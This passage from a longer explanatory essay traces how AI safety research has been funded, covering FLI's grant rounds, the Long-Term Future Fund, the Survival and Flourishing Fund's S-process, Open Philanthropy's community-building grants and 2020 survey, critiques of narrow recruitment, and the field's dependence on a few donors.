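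The competition may have had more influence on other funders. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might also be related to the publicity, but had no specific evidence for this.

### The second round and the drop in funding

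The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid even its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and to get university approval for hiring. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 31 August 2018 as the last day of the multi-year grants. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* was for projects starting the next day, so there was no gap between the funding periods, but much less money was available.

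| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Nearly 300 | 181 |
| Amount requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Total of listed awards | $6.70 million | $2.00 million |
| Median award | $125,000 | $222,000 |

Based on application figures in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), about 6 per cent of applicants succeeded in 2018, half the rate of 2015. If each round's money is spread over three years, annual funding fell from $2.2 million to about $670,000. The typical award was much larger in 2018, so fewer teams had to manage on very small budgets.

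The second round also had a narrower subject, artificial general intelligence. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for his AI governance programme, and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University received the same amount for a formal study of how to control a very general AI system. The money came from Musk's original pledge (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). In 2015 FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas looked most promising (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The second round used only half of that, and it is unclear what happened to the rest.

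Only two lead researchers, Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, appear in both lists of winners. The other 35 did not necessarily leave AI safety, since the second round had only ten places and some of them had found larger funders. Russell had his centre at Berkeley, and AI Impacts had support from Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, who won $50,000 in 2015, went to OpenAI.

These examples are a poor test of the competition because all three were already involved in AI safety. FLI's more ambitious goal was to attract academics from outside the field. Ermon may be one success, since his 2015 project was about reliable statistical reasoning and his 2018 project about learning human values. A proper test would follow all 37 lead researchers for several years and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Without one, it is hard to say how many newcomers stayed in the field.

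### Pooled funds and small grants

A competition with a fixed deadline and outside reviewers is cumbersome for someone who needs $20,000 to study for six months. A pooled fund is simpler because many donors contribute to it and a small group of managers decides how to spend the money.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as one of the Effective Altruism Funds. It supports work on the long-term future, including AI safety and pandemics. In its early years it took applications in rounds. The LTFF's *August 2019* (2019) lists 13 grants from a round that was open for about a month. They totalled $415,697, an average of about $32,000 each. The managers published their reasons, and the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation, so readers could see the best case for each grant but were less likely to learn why another manager had doubts.

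The fund later grew a great deal. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000. The typical applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The managers accepted half of the applications they considered fully and 37.4 per cent of all applications, so they rejected about a quarter after only a quick look. Applicants had a much better chance than in either of FLI's competitions, although the grants were smaller and the applicants different.

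The survey that estimated the field's funding at $111.2 million in 2024 also compares the sizes of AI safety grants. The table adds FLI's 2015 awards to that comparison.

| Funder | Median grant | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $25,000 | About $37,000 (all causes, 2022–23) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | $274,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $125,000 | $181,000 |
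| Open Philanthropy | $257,000 | $1.67 million |

Open Philanthropy's average grant is more than six times its median because a few very large grants raise the average. The medians are a better guide to what an ordinary applicant receives. A median LTFF grant typically covers one person's costs for part of a year, while a median Open Philanthropy grant would pay a small team.

The differences also reflect the cost of making a decision. If a careful investigation takes $5,000 of staff time, that is 20 per cent of a $25,000 grant but only 2 per cent of a $257,000 grant. A fund for small grants has to decide quickly or spend much of its money on deciding. It can accept a higher risk of error on each grant, but hundreds of small mistakes can still add up to a large loss.

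Quick decisions also depend on what the managers already know about people, so conflicts of interest are common. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent AI safety research with Evan Hubinger of MIRI, who was one of the fund's managers. *May 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) discloses that Hubinger stayed out of the vote and the final discussion. Recusal is reasonable, but it can't remove all of his influence if the other managers respect his opinion and know that he wants to work with the applicant.

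Outsiders also have no way to check grants that are kept private. The LTFF can make anonymous grants, or pass an application to a private donor who doesn't have to report it. In the 2022–23 period, 52 recipients of $1.41 million in total asked that their grants not be reported publicly. Some people may have good reasons to keep a career change private.

### Tallinn's move to other people's judgement

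Tallinn also began giving through an intermediary in 2017, when, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, he funded a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that also employed researchers for Russell's centre. An intermediary could find recipients and handle payments for him, but it made his giving harder to trace. In 2018, for example, FLI thanked BERI and Tallinn as separate donors.

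From 2019 Tallinn gave mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A copy of SFF's home page on Longterm Wiki lists about $152 million in gifts and grants from 2019 to 2025, including $35 million in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund — Revenue* gives a more exact figure of $34.3 million for the 2025 round, but marks it as unverifiable. Tallinn was also the main donor to the first round of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that aimed to give away $5 million.

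SFF's grants are usually much larger than the LTFF's. Tallinn asks several people, called recommenders, to assess the applications rather than choosing the grants himself. He then combines their views using a method called the S-process.

### How the S-process works

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the "S" stands for "simulation". The main input is a marginal value function, which describes how much good the next dollar would do for an applicant, given how much the applicant already has. The value normally falls as the grant grows. For example, the first $100,000 might let a new group hire its director, while the fifth $100,000 might only add to its reserves.

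For every application, each recommender gives a function that describes how valuable additional money would be. Its most important settings are the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their numbers. In the first round, at the end of 2019, they used a spreadsheet.

Tallinn and any other funders provide a second set of functions, which express how much each funder values deferring to each recommender, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*. For example, a funder might want one recommender to direct the first $1 million but prefer a different recommender after that. The process then simulates many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders and shows which applicants would receive it.

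The result isn't binding. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* notes that funders can still make grants that the process doesn't endorse.

### Two recommenders and three applicants

As a simplified example of how the numbers become grants, suppose a funder has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. Each gives it to the applicant with whom they think it would do the most good, taking into account what both have already given.

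The table lists the value each of them puts on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10, 7, 4 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Training course | 6, 5, 2 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Forecasting website | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 1 |

The allocation takes four steps:

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the research group, which she values at 10.
2. Ben gives $100,000 to the website, which he values at 9.
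3. Ana compares the research group's second $100,000, at 7, with the course's first, at 6. She chooses the research group.
4. Ben compares the course's first $100,000, at 7, with the website's second, at 6. He chooses the course.

The research group gets $200,000, and the course and the website get $100,000 each.

If the funder had averaged the two sets of numbers, the research group's first two blocks would have scored 8 and 5.5, the course's 6.5 and 5, and the website's first block only 4.5. The research group and the course would have received $200,000 each, and the website nothing. Averaging favours applicants that everyone rates fairly well, while the S-process can fund an applicant that only one person rates very highly.

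Ben can't get more money for the website by writing 90 instead of 9, because in this version his numbers only affect how he uses his own turns. But he doesn't need many turns. If the funder trusted Ana more and gave her three of the four, Ben would still use his only turn on the website, and the final grants would be the same.

### One enthusiastic recommender

SFF designed the S-process to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about. This suits hits-based giving, because a committee that requires general agreement tends to miss unusual projects. Such a committee may also waste time on arguments that the S-process can avoid, because one recommender doesn't have to persuade another before supporting an application.

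The drawback is that one person's mistake can be expensive. In the example, if Ben raised his value for the website's second $100,000 from 6 to 8, he would spend both of his turns on the website. It would get half the budget although Ana thinks it is worthless, and the course, which both of them like, would get nothing. With more recommenders, each would usually control a smaller share, so a mistake would do less damage.

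A mistake is worse if the project could do harm. Ana would give a zero both to a website that would achieve nothing and to one that would spread dangerous information. If several recommenders judge a harmful project independently, the most optimistic of them may fund it even when the others are right to be worried. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* lists a veto among the features of the first round. A veto could prevent such grants, but if recommenders used it freely, they would soon fund only what everyone accepts, as before.

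Recommenders may also have a reason to hide their opinions. If Ben thinks highly of the research group but expects Ana to fund it, he can give it a low number and save his turns for his own favourites. If Ana expects the same of him, the group may get too little from both of them. Discussion before the final numbers should reduce this problem if the recommenders are honest with one another.

Conflicts of interest are more serious in the S-process than under averaging. If one of six committee members gives a friend's organisation an inflated score, the other five scores will dilute it. In the S-process, the same person may be able to fund the organisation alone. The obvious safeguard is to exclude recommenders from decisions about organisations they work for or have close ties to, as the LTFF did with Hubinger. In a small field, this could remove the best-informed opinion, but keeping it means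 relying on someone who may benefit from the grant.

Publishing recommenders' names also helps outsiders look for links between recommenders and grantees, though they can't do this for any recommender who stays anonymous. In 2024, SFF divided its round into a Main Track, a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, and named the six recommenders who had agreed to be public, including the writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Irene Solaiman.

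The process does less to address Tallinn's own conflicts of interest. He co-founded FLI and CSER and owns a large stake in Anthropic, and many AI safety groups study or criticise AI companies. Independent recommenders can bring him projects he would not have chosen, including some that may hurt his investments. But he decides how far to defer to each recommender, and he can make a different grant if he doesn't like the result.

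## Paying for training, career advice and community building

A $25,000 grant to one person rarely pays for an important discovery, but it may bring that person into a field for decades. From 2016 Open Philanthropy spent much larger sums on career advice, student groups, summer schools and doctorates, mainly because they too might bring people into the field.

### Why early money might matter most

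The case for capacity building starts from the way a field grows. If a field starts with 20 people and doubles in size at the end of every third year, it does 1,860 person-years of work in 15 years, only 60 of them (about 3 per cent) in the first three years. A grant in those three years that made all the later work 1 per cent better would be worth 18 person-years, almost a third of the work the field did in that period. An early donor should therefore care a lot about who joins because of a grant, what they believe and whom they recruit.

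This argument holds only if the field grows. If the field had stayed at 20 people, there would have been little later work to improve, and the donor would have done better to pay for research. Bad assumptions can also spread through a growing field as easily as good ones. The argument is weaker if transformative AI is close, because a student who starts a doctorate now may not finish in time to help.

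The years from 2000 to 2010 fit the theory fairly well. Later technical research seems to draw little on the Singularity Institute's early papers, apart from those on decision theory, but the institute's blog and fellowships brought in people who stayed. FHI's early work gave Bostrom the academic standing that later helped *Superintelligence* find a wide audience. Toby Ord, an FHI researcher, helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It became one of the starting points of effective altruism. GiveWell's first donors weren't funding AI safety, but they helped build the staff and reputation that Open Philanthropy grew out of.

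A donor in 2005 could hardly have predicted any of this. The history covers organisations that turned out to matter, and a fair test would also include those from the same decade that attracted nobody.

### How other young fields grew

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for evidence outside AI. He found that philanthropists had already tried most of the obvious methods of growing a field, and that these "often work". The methods for academic subjects included workshops, fellowships, professorships and new centres, while those for movements included student clubs, local meetings and popular media.

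Bioethics was the case he studied most carefully. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took over the subject. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund their first major institute, the Hastings Center. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded a second, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

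In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent of schools required one by 1984. Doctors had not written a textbook because nobody had needed one, so teachers used a book by early staff of the Kennedy institute. A small group with foundation money thus decided how later generations of doctors would learn to think about ethics, much as the theory of capacity building predicts.

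Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and then "got lucky", because American doctors had left the subject open. Baker, the historian he quotes at length, contrasts this with Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists remained second-rank advisers. The new ideas were available on both continents, so the grants probably can't explain the whole difference.

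Advocates of cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology promoted their fields to the public before doing much scientific work, and were rude about the scientists in neighbouring fields. Both fields did badly, plausibly in part because of the resulting hostility. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about how MIRI behaved towards others.

The history of neoliberalism shows that decades of spending on ideas can succeed, but those ideas suited the large companies and rich owners who paid for them. Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mainly through many small donors, who often gained nothing material. AI safety was unusual because it had a few very large donors but, at first, offered them no obvious profit.

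These lessons are useful but tentative. Muehlhauser's summary, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), lists eight fields, and he studied all but bioethics fairly quickly. He also chose cases partly because good sources existed, which favours fields that grew large enough for somebody to write their history.

### From a refusal to regular grants

In 2015 Open Philanthropy explained why it wasn't funding organisations that promoted effective altruism. It had made one small grant of this kind and didn't plan many more. (The explanation did not cover organisations working on catastrophic risks.)

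Open Philanthropy's main obstacle was staff time, because the few people who could have led the work were all useful elsewhere. Making an occasional grant would have been quicker, but it feared that other donors would take a grant as an endorsement and the lack of one as a criticism. It also relied on people in the movement for frank criticism, and thought they might become less frank if they hoped for money.

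The funder also had a conflict of interest. Groups that promoted effective altruism often promoted GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, so it would gain by supporting the groups that praised it most. Finally, it thought that existing donors knew these organisations well, were already meeting most of their needs, and might give less if it began funding them too.

Open Philanthropy said it would reconsider as its staff and the movement grew, and it soon did. By 2016 Karnofsky had also become more impressed by the movement. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* lists the potential of the movement's ideas and people among three subjects on which his views had changed "fairly dramatically".

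Open Philanthropy funded CFAR and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, and later funded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In September 2016 Good Ventures gave $1,032,947 in general support to Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their future gains to charity.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, became one of the largest recipients. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017) records the first large grant. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)* and *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2019)* copy Open Philanthropy's text on the next two. Open Philanthropy lists the other two on its own site, including the $7.5 million award of 2021.

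| Award to CEA | Amount | Who led the decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $2,500,000 | Nick Beckstead |
| June 2018 | $2,688,000 | Nick Beckstead |
| February 2019 | $2,756,250 | Committee |
| September 2019 | $1,755,921 | Committee |
| February 2021 | $7,500,000 | Committee |
| Total | $17,200,171 | |

The total excludes another grant, made in January 2020. Part of the September 2019 award was for CEA to pass on as community-building grants, so here too some of the money went through an intermediary.

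The conflicts that Open Philanthropy had feared in 2015 soon arose. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) discloses that Beckstead was a trustee of CEA when he investigated the first grant. He must have known the organisation very well, but a trustee's duty to help his charity can conflict with a funder's interest in giving it no more than it can use.

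Other grants paid for training more directly. FHI received $939,263 for new doctoral places at Oxford, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. MIRI expected each person in its $150,000 retraining programme to need three to six months, according to Open Philanthropy. If a stipend cost $5,000 a month, the grant would have paid for five to ten people. It would have been good value if even one of them became a good researcher, stayed in the field for ten years and wouldn't have entered it anyway.

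In July 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation received $1 million over two years for research and operations. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* also lists this grant under capacity building, so the category is broader than training. It can include research by organisations that the funder values partly for the community around them.

### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

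By 2019 Open Philanthropy was finding it hard to decide how much to give each of these organisations. A programme officer could often say that CEA or MIRI deserved support, but had no good way to choose between $2 million and $3 million. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes an experiment that replaced the single officer's recommendation with one from a group of staff and trusted outside advisers.

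The members read and discussed material from the organisations, including each one's room for more funding. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations to set the grants.

Suppose four committee members have $4 million to divide between two organisations. Three would each give the first organisation $3 million and save $1 million. The fourth would give the first $1 million and the second $3 million. If the committee averages these choices, the first organisation gets $2.5 million, the second gets $750,000, and the committee saves $750,000. A majority vote would have given the second organisation nothing. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave some scope for individual judgement, and so for long shots.

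The method also rewards exaggeration. If the fourth member thought $750,000 was right for the second organisation, and knew nobody else would support it, she would have to vote for $3 million to get it. Discussion among people who trust one another may limit this, but a group of close colleagues is less likely to notice a mistake they all share.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it believed it was giving these organisations less oversight than it should, considering how much of their funding it provided. It also warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations.

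The published decisions did little to correct this. The brief explanation for MIRI's 2019 grant appears in nearly the same words on the pages for CEA and FHI. The pages gave the exact amount of each grant but didn't explain why it had gone up or down. Open Philanthropy ended the experiment in February 2022 and handed the work to two grantmaking teams.

### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a survey to find out what had brought promising people into work on the long-term future, including AI safety and biosecurity. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to make better grants. He ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area.

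People could take part only by invitation. Advisers in fields such as AI safety recommended people whose careers they thought would do a lot of good, and who had mostly come to their attention since mid-2017. As a rough test, an adviser had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. Almost 90 per cent of them (217) replied, although the questions probably took most of them about three hours.

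Respondents first described what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They could name anything, including a parent or a school. Later they rated 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had listed. Rose used the answers to build four measures.

| Measure | Did the survey suggest names? | What it counts |
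|---|---|---|
| Top factors | No | The four most important influences of any kind |
| Mentions | No | Anything that came up in the open answers |
| Impact points | Yes | Ratings of all 34 items |
| Top influences | Yes | The three most important of the 34 |

An answer of "slightly helped" earned 1 impact point, "helped" earned 3 and "helped a lot" earned 10, with matching negative scores for harm. Ten people who found a book slightly helpful therefore counted as much as one person it had helped a lot. Another reasonable scale could have produced a different ranking.

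Rose also weighted each person by how valuable their career looked. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support helped set these weights, so a group that decided grants to CEA, MIRI and FHI also influenced a survey that Open Philanthropy would use to judge those organisations. Most results were similar with and without the weights. OpenAI was the main exception, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

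Seven influences did well on several measures:

- 80,000 Hours
- CEA, mostly because of its conferences
- local and university effective altruism groups
- FHI
- the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, the moral philosopher

OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong did well on some measures and less well on others. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit given to listed items, writing 20 to 30 per cent, and groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 per cent. On the one measure that could include individual people, conversations with them received about 30 per cent of the credit, twice as much as writing.

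The highest-scoring of the survey's 34 items received about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring, and none received more than 10 per cent of the total. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought a few efforts might be more than a hundred times as important as the rest. University groups accounted for 65 to 75 per cent of the credit for all effective altruism groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40 to 55 per cent.

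### How much the survey can prove

Rose describes the respondents as mostly success stories, and the survey contains very little about people who tried this work and left, or who went to one meeting and disliked it. Suppose 20 respondents credit a course that taught 1,000 people, and ten credit a workshop that taught 40. The course looks twice as good in the survey, but 25 per cent of the workshop's participants became respondents, compared with 2 per cent of the course's. Rose's rankings also don't adjust for an organisation's size or cost, so they don't show a funder where to give next.

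The advisers were also likely to know people who had passed through the organisations they themselves knew, and some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list. A good researcher who came to AI safety through an ordinary computer science department was less likely to be invited.

Relying on self-reports is another problem, because people often don't know what changed their minds. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when the survey suggested names, but thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents had to think of names themselves. Rose recommended mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's ranking, since respondents knew who would read their answers and may have been crediting it for organisations it funded. Respondents' memories were also unreliable. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named an organisation or other listed item as one of the biggest influences on their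 lives, then ranked something they hadn't mentioned above it when they saw the list.

The hardest problem is dividing credit for one career. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a university group because of it, and later find a job through 80,000 Hours. If every step was necessary, the book, the group and 80,000 Hours could each correctly be credited with the whole career, and a funder who added up their reports would count one researcher three times. If the student would have found AI safety by another route, none of them deserves much credit. The survey's percentages add up to 100, which avoids triple counting, but they don't show what would have happened without a particular group. The survey also covered this, but none of the four measures uses the answers.

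The timing makes it even harder to credit Open Philanthropy's grants. The average respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, when Open Philanthropy was still declining to fund groups that promoted them. Rose thinks most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. Earlier donors therefore deserve some of the credit, and the survey is better evidence that this kind of work can succeed than that Open Philanthropy's grants succeeded.

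A larger, open survey from the same year, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, gave partly similar results. Among its respondents, 38.7 per cent named personal contacts as one of the biggest influences on their ability to do good, 37.1 per cent named the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6 per cent named effective altruism groups. GiveWell ranked third, at 32.1 per cent, but is absent from Rose's list of the strongest influences. This is unsurprising, since GiveWell focuses on present-day charity and Rose surveyed people interested in the long-term future. The two surveys agree best on 80,000 Hours and groups. Neither could compare respondents with similar people who had never encountered these influences.

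### The charge of narrow recruitment

Some of the survey's figures are also useful to critics. Rose reports that 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, 68 per cent had studied science, engineering or another technical subject, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working on one. For first degrees alone, 44 per cent had attended a top-15 university, compared with about 15 per cent in the open survey of 2019. Open Philanthropy chose the respondents, so these figures describe the people it and its advisers considered promising rather than everyone in the field. That may be the more relevant group for a complaint about funders' taste.

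*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal First Monday, makes the broader criticism that recruitment and research in AI safety reinforce each other. It describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true, and examines its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

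They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models, while still reading safety research on the same forums. At each stage, the people who recommend the next step also help decide which ideas are worth taking seriously. A newcomer who doubted that AI threatened humanity might leave, and the people who remained would see more agreement than the evidence justified.

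*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the study, highlighting the community's close networks, its reliance on trust and reputation, and the danger of a monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and make their claims easy for outsiders to check. This could improve the research without changing who does it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of the burdens of academia but may have lost some of its strengths.

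Ahmed and colleagues give a convincing account of how such a community could sustain itself. They deliberately focus on AI safety and don't examine parallel groups in depth, such as researchers who study the present harms of AI. Their study therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Most of those fields also began with a few people who knew each other, and early bioethics had its own shared assumptions.

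Open Philanthropy had answered parts of this criticism before the study appeared. In a 2015 post, it gave the danger of distorting the movement as a reason for caution, and the post's writer publicly disagreed with slogans he thought overconfident, such as the claim that global poverty is a "rounding error" beside other causes. Its survey team admitted it had probably missed many people doing valuable work. It had also funded academic research outside the movement, through FLI's competition and Russell's centre.

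These answers show that the funder knew about the problem, but they don't solve it. The 2015 warning came just before the funder began to support the movement on a large scale. Its advisers then looked for promising people largely among those they already knew, which is a quick and easy way to recruit but reveals little about what outsiders would do differently.

The results are less uniform than the critics' account might suggest. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, while Anthropic, whose founders had close ties to the same circle, is building very capable systems. People who read the same books and went to the same conferences can evidently disagree about almost everything a government should do. They still tend to believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which is the belief that narrow recruitment is most likely to shield from challenge.

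### More recent grants

Some later grants for community building were large. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley, received $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. In September 2024, CEA's team for local groups received a much smaller grant of £240,000 (about $323,000), according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)*, which includes the funder's text.

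In July 2025, Open Philanthropy's website listed a grant of £686,000 (about $866,000) to Pivotal Research, whose fellowships give students guidance while they do research on global catastrophic risks. It also listed a $582,000 exit grant to FABRIC, which runs summer programmes for teenagers, to cover about a year of its costs. A Longterm Wiki list of the funder's grants includes $223,000 in June 2025 for a cybersecurity bootcamp at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Each of these grants is much smaller than CEA's first large grant in 2017, but a handful of awards can't show whether total spending on training rose or fell.

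The decision on FABRIC is slightly at odds with the 2020 survey. Respondents first heard about effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, but thought on average that 16 would have been best for them.

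## Dependence on a few funders

FABRIC's exit grant gave it about a year to find other donors. How hard that is depends on how much of the field's money comes from funders other than Open Philanthropy.

### The largest funder's share

The table shows AI safety grants by funder for three years, in millions of dollars. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, and the 2015 figures are the awards from FLI's competition.

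| | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, through FLI | 5.5 | – | – |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.2 | 46.0 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | – | 30.0 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | – | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 80.3 | 80.8 |
| Largest funder's share | 82% | 57% | 79% |

Open Philanthropy soon replaced Musk as the largest donor. Its share in the years before 2023 depends heavily on whether multi-year grants are counted in full when awarded or spread over their term. The OpenAI grant alone was more than three times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The five-year award to CSET that January was larger than this, so 80,000 Hours must have spread it over several years or left it out.

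Total AI safety funding hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave less than half as much and Open Philanthropy gave $17.6 million more. Open Philanthropy also funds some of the other funders. It gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023. If two-thirds of that went to AI safety, Open Philanthropy's share of that year's total was about 60 per cent rather than 57.

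Counting other kinds of spending lowers the share. The next table starts with the three funds of 2023 and adds the survey's rough estimates for companies and universities.

| What the total includes | Total, $ million | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| The three funds | 80 | 57% |
| The funds and company safety teams | 112 | 41% |
| The funds, companies and universities (best guess) | 123 | 37% |
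| The funds, companies and universities (highest estimate) | 176 | 26% |

Open Philanthropy accounts for 57 per cent of the survey's own 2024 total of $111.2 million. Its share would be 34 per cent of a broader total of $189 million that includes company teams and FLI's cryptocurrency money.

One-off gifts can change the ranking of funders even more. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665 million, almost twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by about 2024. If the whole gift counted as AI safety funding, Buterin would be the largest donor in the field's history. But FLI also works on other risks and did not spend the money at once. Spending a tenth of a $500 million fund each year would have made FLI the second-largest funder in 2024, after Open Philanthropy.

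The narrow count is the most useful for a non-profit looking for money, because a non-profit cannot apply for the budget of Google DeepMind's safety team.

### How dependence works

Smaller donors may take Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund an organisation as a sign of poor quality, as Open Philanthropy's staff had feared in 2015. But a refusal can have many other causes, and other donors see only that there was no grant. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, mentions think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear under American influence, political campaigns that a foundation can't legally support, and new organisations too small for a busy funder to notice.

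Organisations also fit their plans to what the funder seems to want. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave an example in the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He had worked on SFF and Lightspeed Grants partly to bring new donors into the field, and he says Open Philanthropy discouraged him several times. Open Philanthropy also declined to fund Lightspeed, which was one of the main reasons he stopped most of his work on it.

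Another participant replied that Tallinn could pay for programmes that distributed his own money, and that a fund containing Open Philanthropy's money would not be independent. That is a good argument against paying for Lightspeed's grants, but Habryka had wanted money only for its development and running costs. Habryka's account rests largely on private conversations. Moskovitz didn't dispute it, and said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded him.

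### A $1 million gap and two funders

Small donors have a different problem, because their gifts may only replace money that a large funder would have given. Suppose a policy institute needs $1 million for next year. A large funder is considering a grant, and a small donor can give $400,000. The effect of the small donor's gift depends on how the large funder decides how much to give.

| Large funder's rule | Institute's income without the small gift | Income with it | Difference |
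|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $600,000 in any case | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Give up to 60% of the total | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the small funder gives, the accounts show $600,000 from one funder and $400,000 from the other under all three rules, so nobody could work out from the grant databases which rule applied.

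Under the first rule, the smaller gift frees $400,000 for the large funder to spend elsewhere, so it isn't wasted. If that money does half as much good per dollar there as it would at the institute, the gift achieves half of what the donor hoped. The third rule makes the gift look better than it is, since the extra $600,000 would otherwise have gone to another organisation.

The small funder could ask which rule applies, but the large funder has a reason to understate how much it would give. If it admits that it would fill the gap, the small funder may give elsewhere. The small funder may also wait to see what happens. If both wait, the institute has to live on its reserves, which may last a new organisation only a few months.

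One response is to stop trying to predict what the large funder will support. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes a donor who gave away about $460,000, most of it from selling OpenAI shares. The donor had previously tried to give on behalf of the whole AI safety community, but switched to projects they were unusually excited about. The large funder is less likely to have supported those projects otherwise, but one person's enthusiasm is a less reliable guide to quality.

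### How much of one budget to supply

Open Philanthropy had reasons to avoid being an organisation's only large donor. In 2024 Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures a "structural risk", especially in work on catastrophic risks. With more donors, an organisation could survive the loss of one. Good Ventures would also spend less time and energy dealing with the consequences of being so much larger than other donors.

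Open Philanthropy often supplied around half of an organisation's budget or more, as it did for MIRI from 2017. It provided about 40 per cent of the LTFF's income in 2022. Todd wrote that by 2024, an organisation that Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80 per cent of its money from it.

A strict limit would have left many early AI safety organisations with little funding, because they had hardly any donors besides Open Philanthropy. Under the third rule in the example, an institute with no other donor gets nothing. Open Philanthropy could have tried harder to find other donors, but according to Berger, it concentrated for years on finding enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and planned to advise other donors once it had met them.

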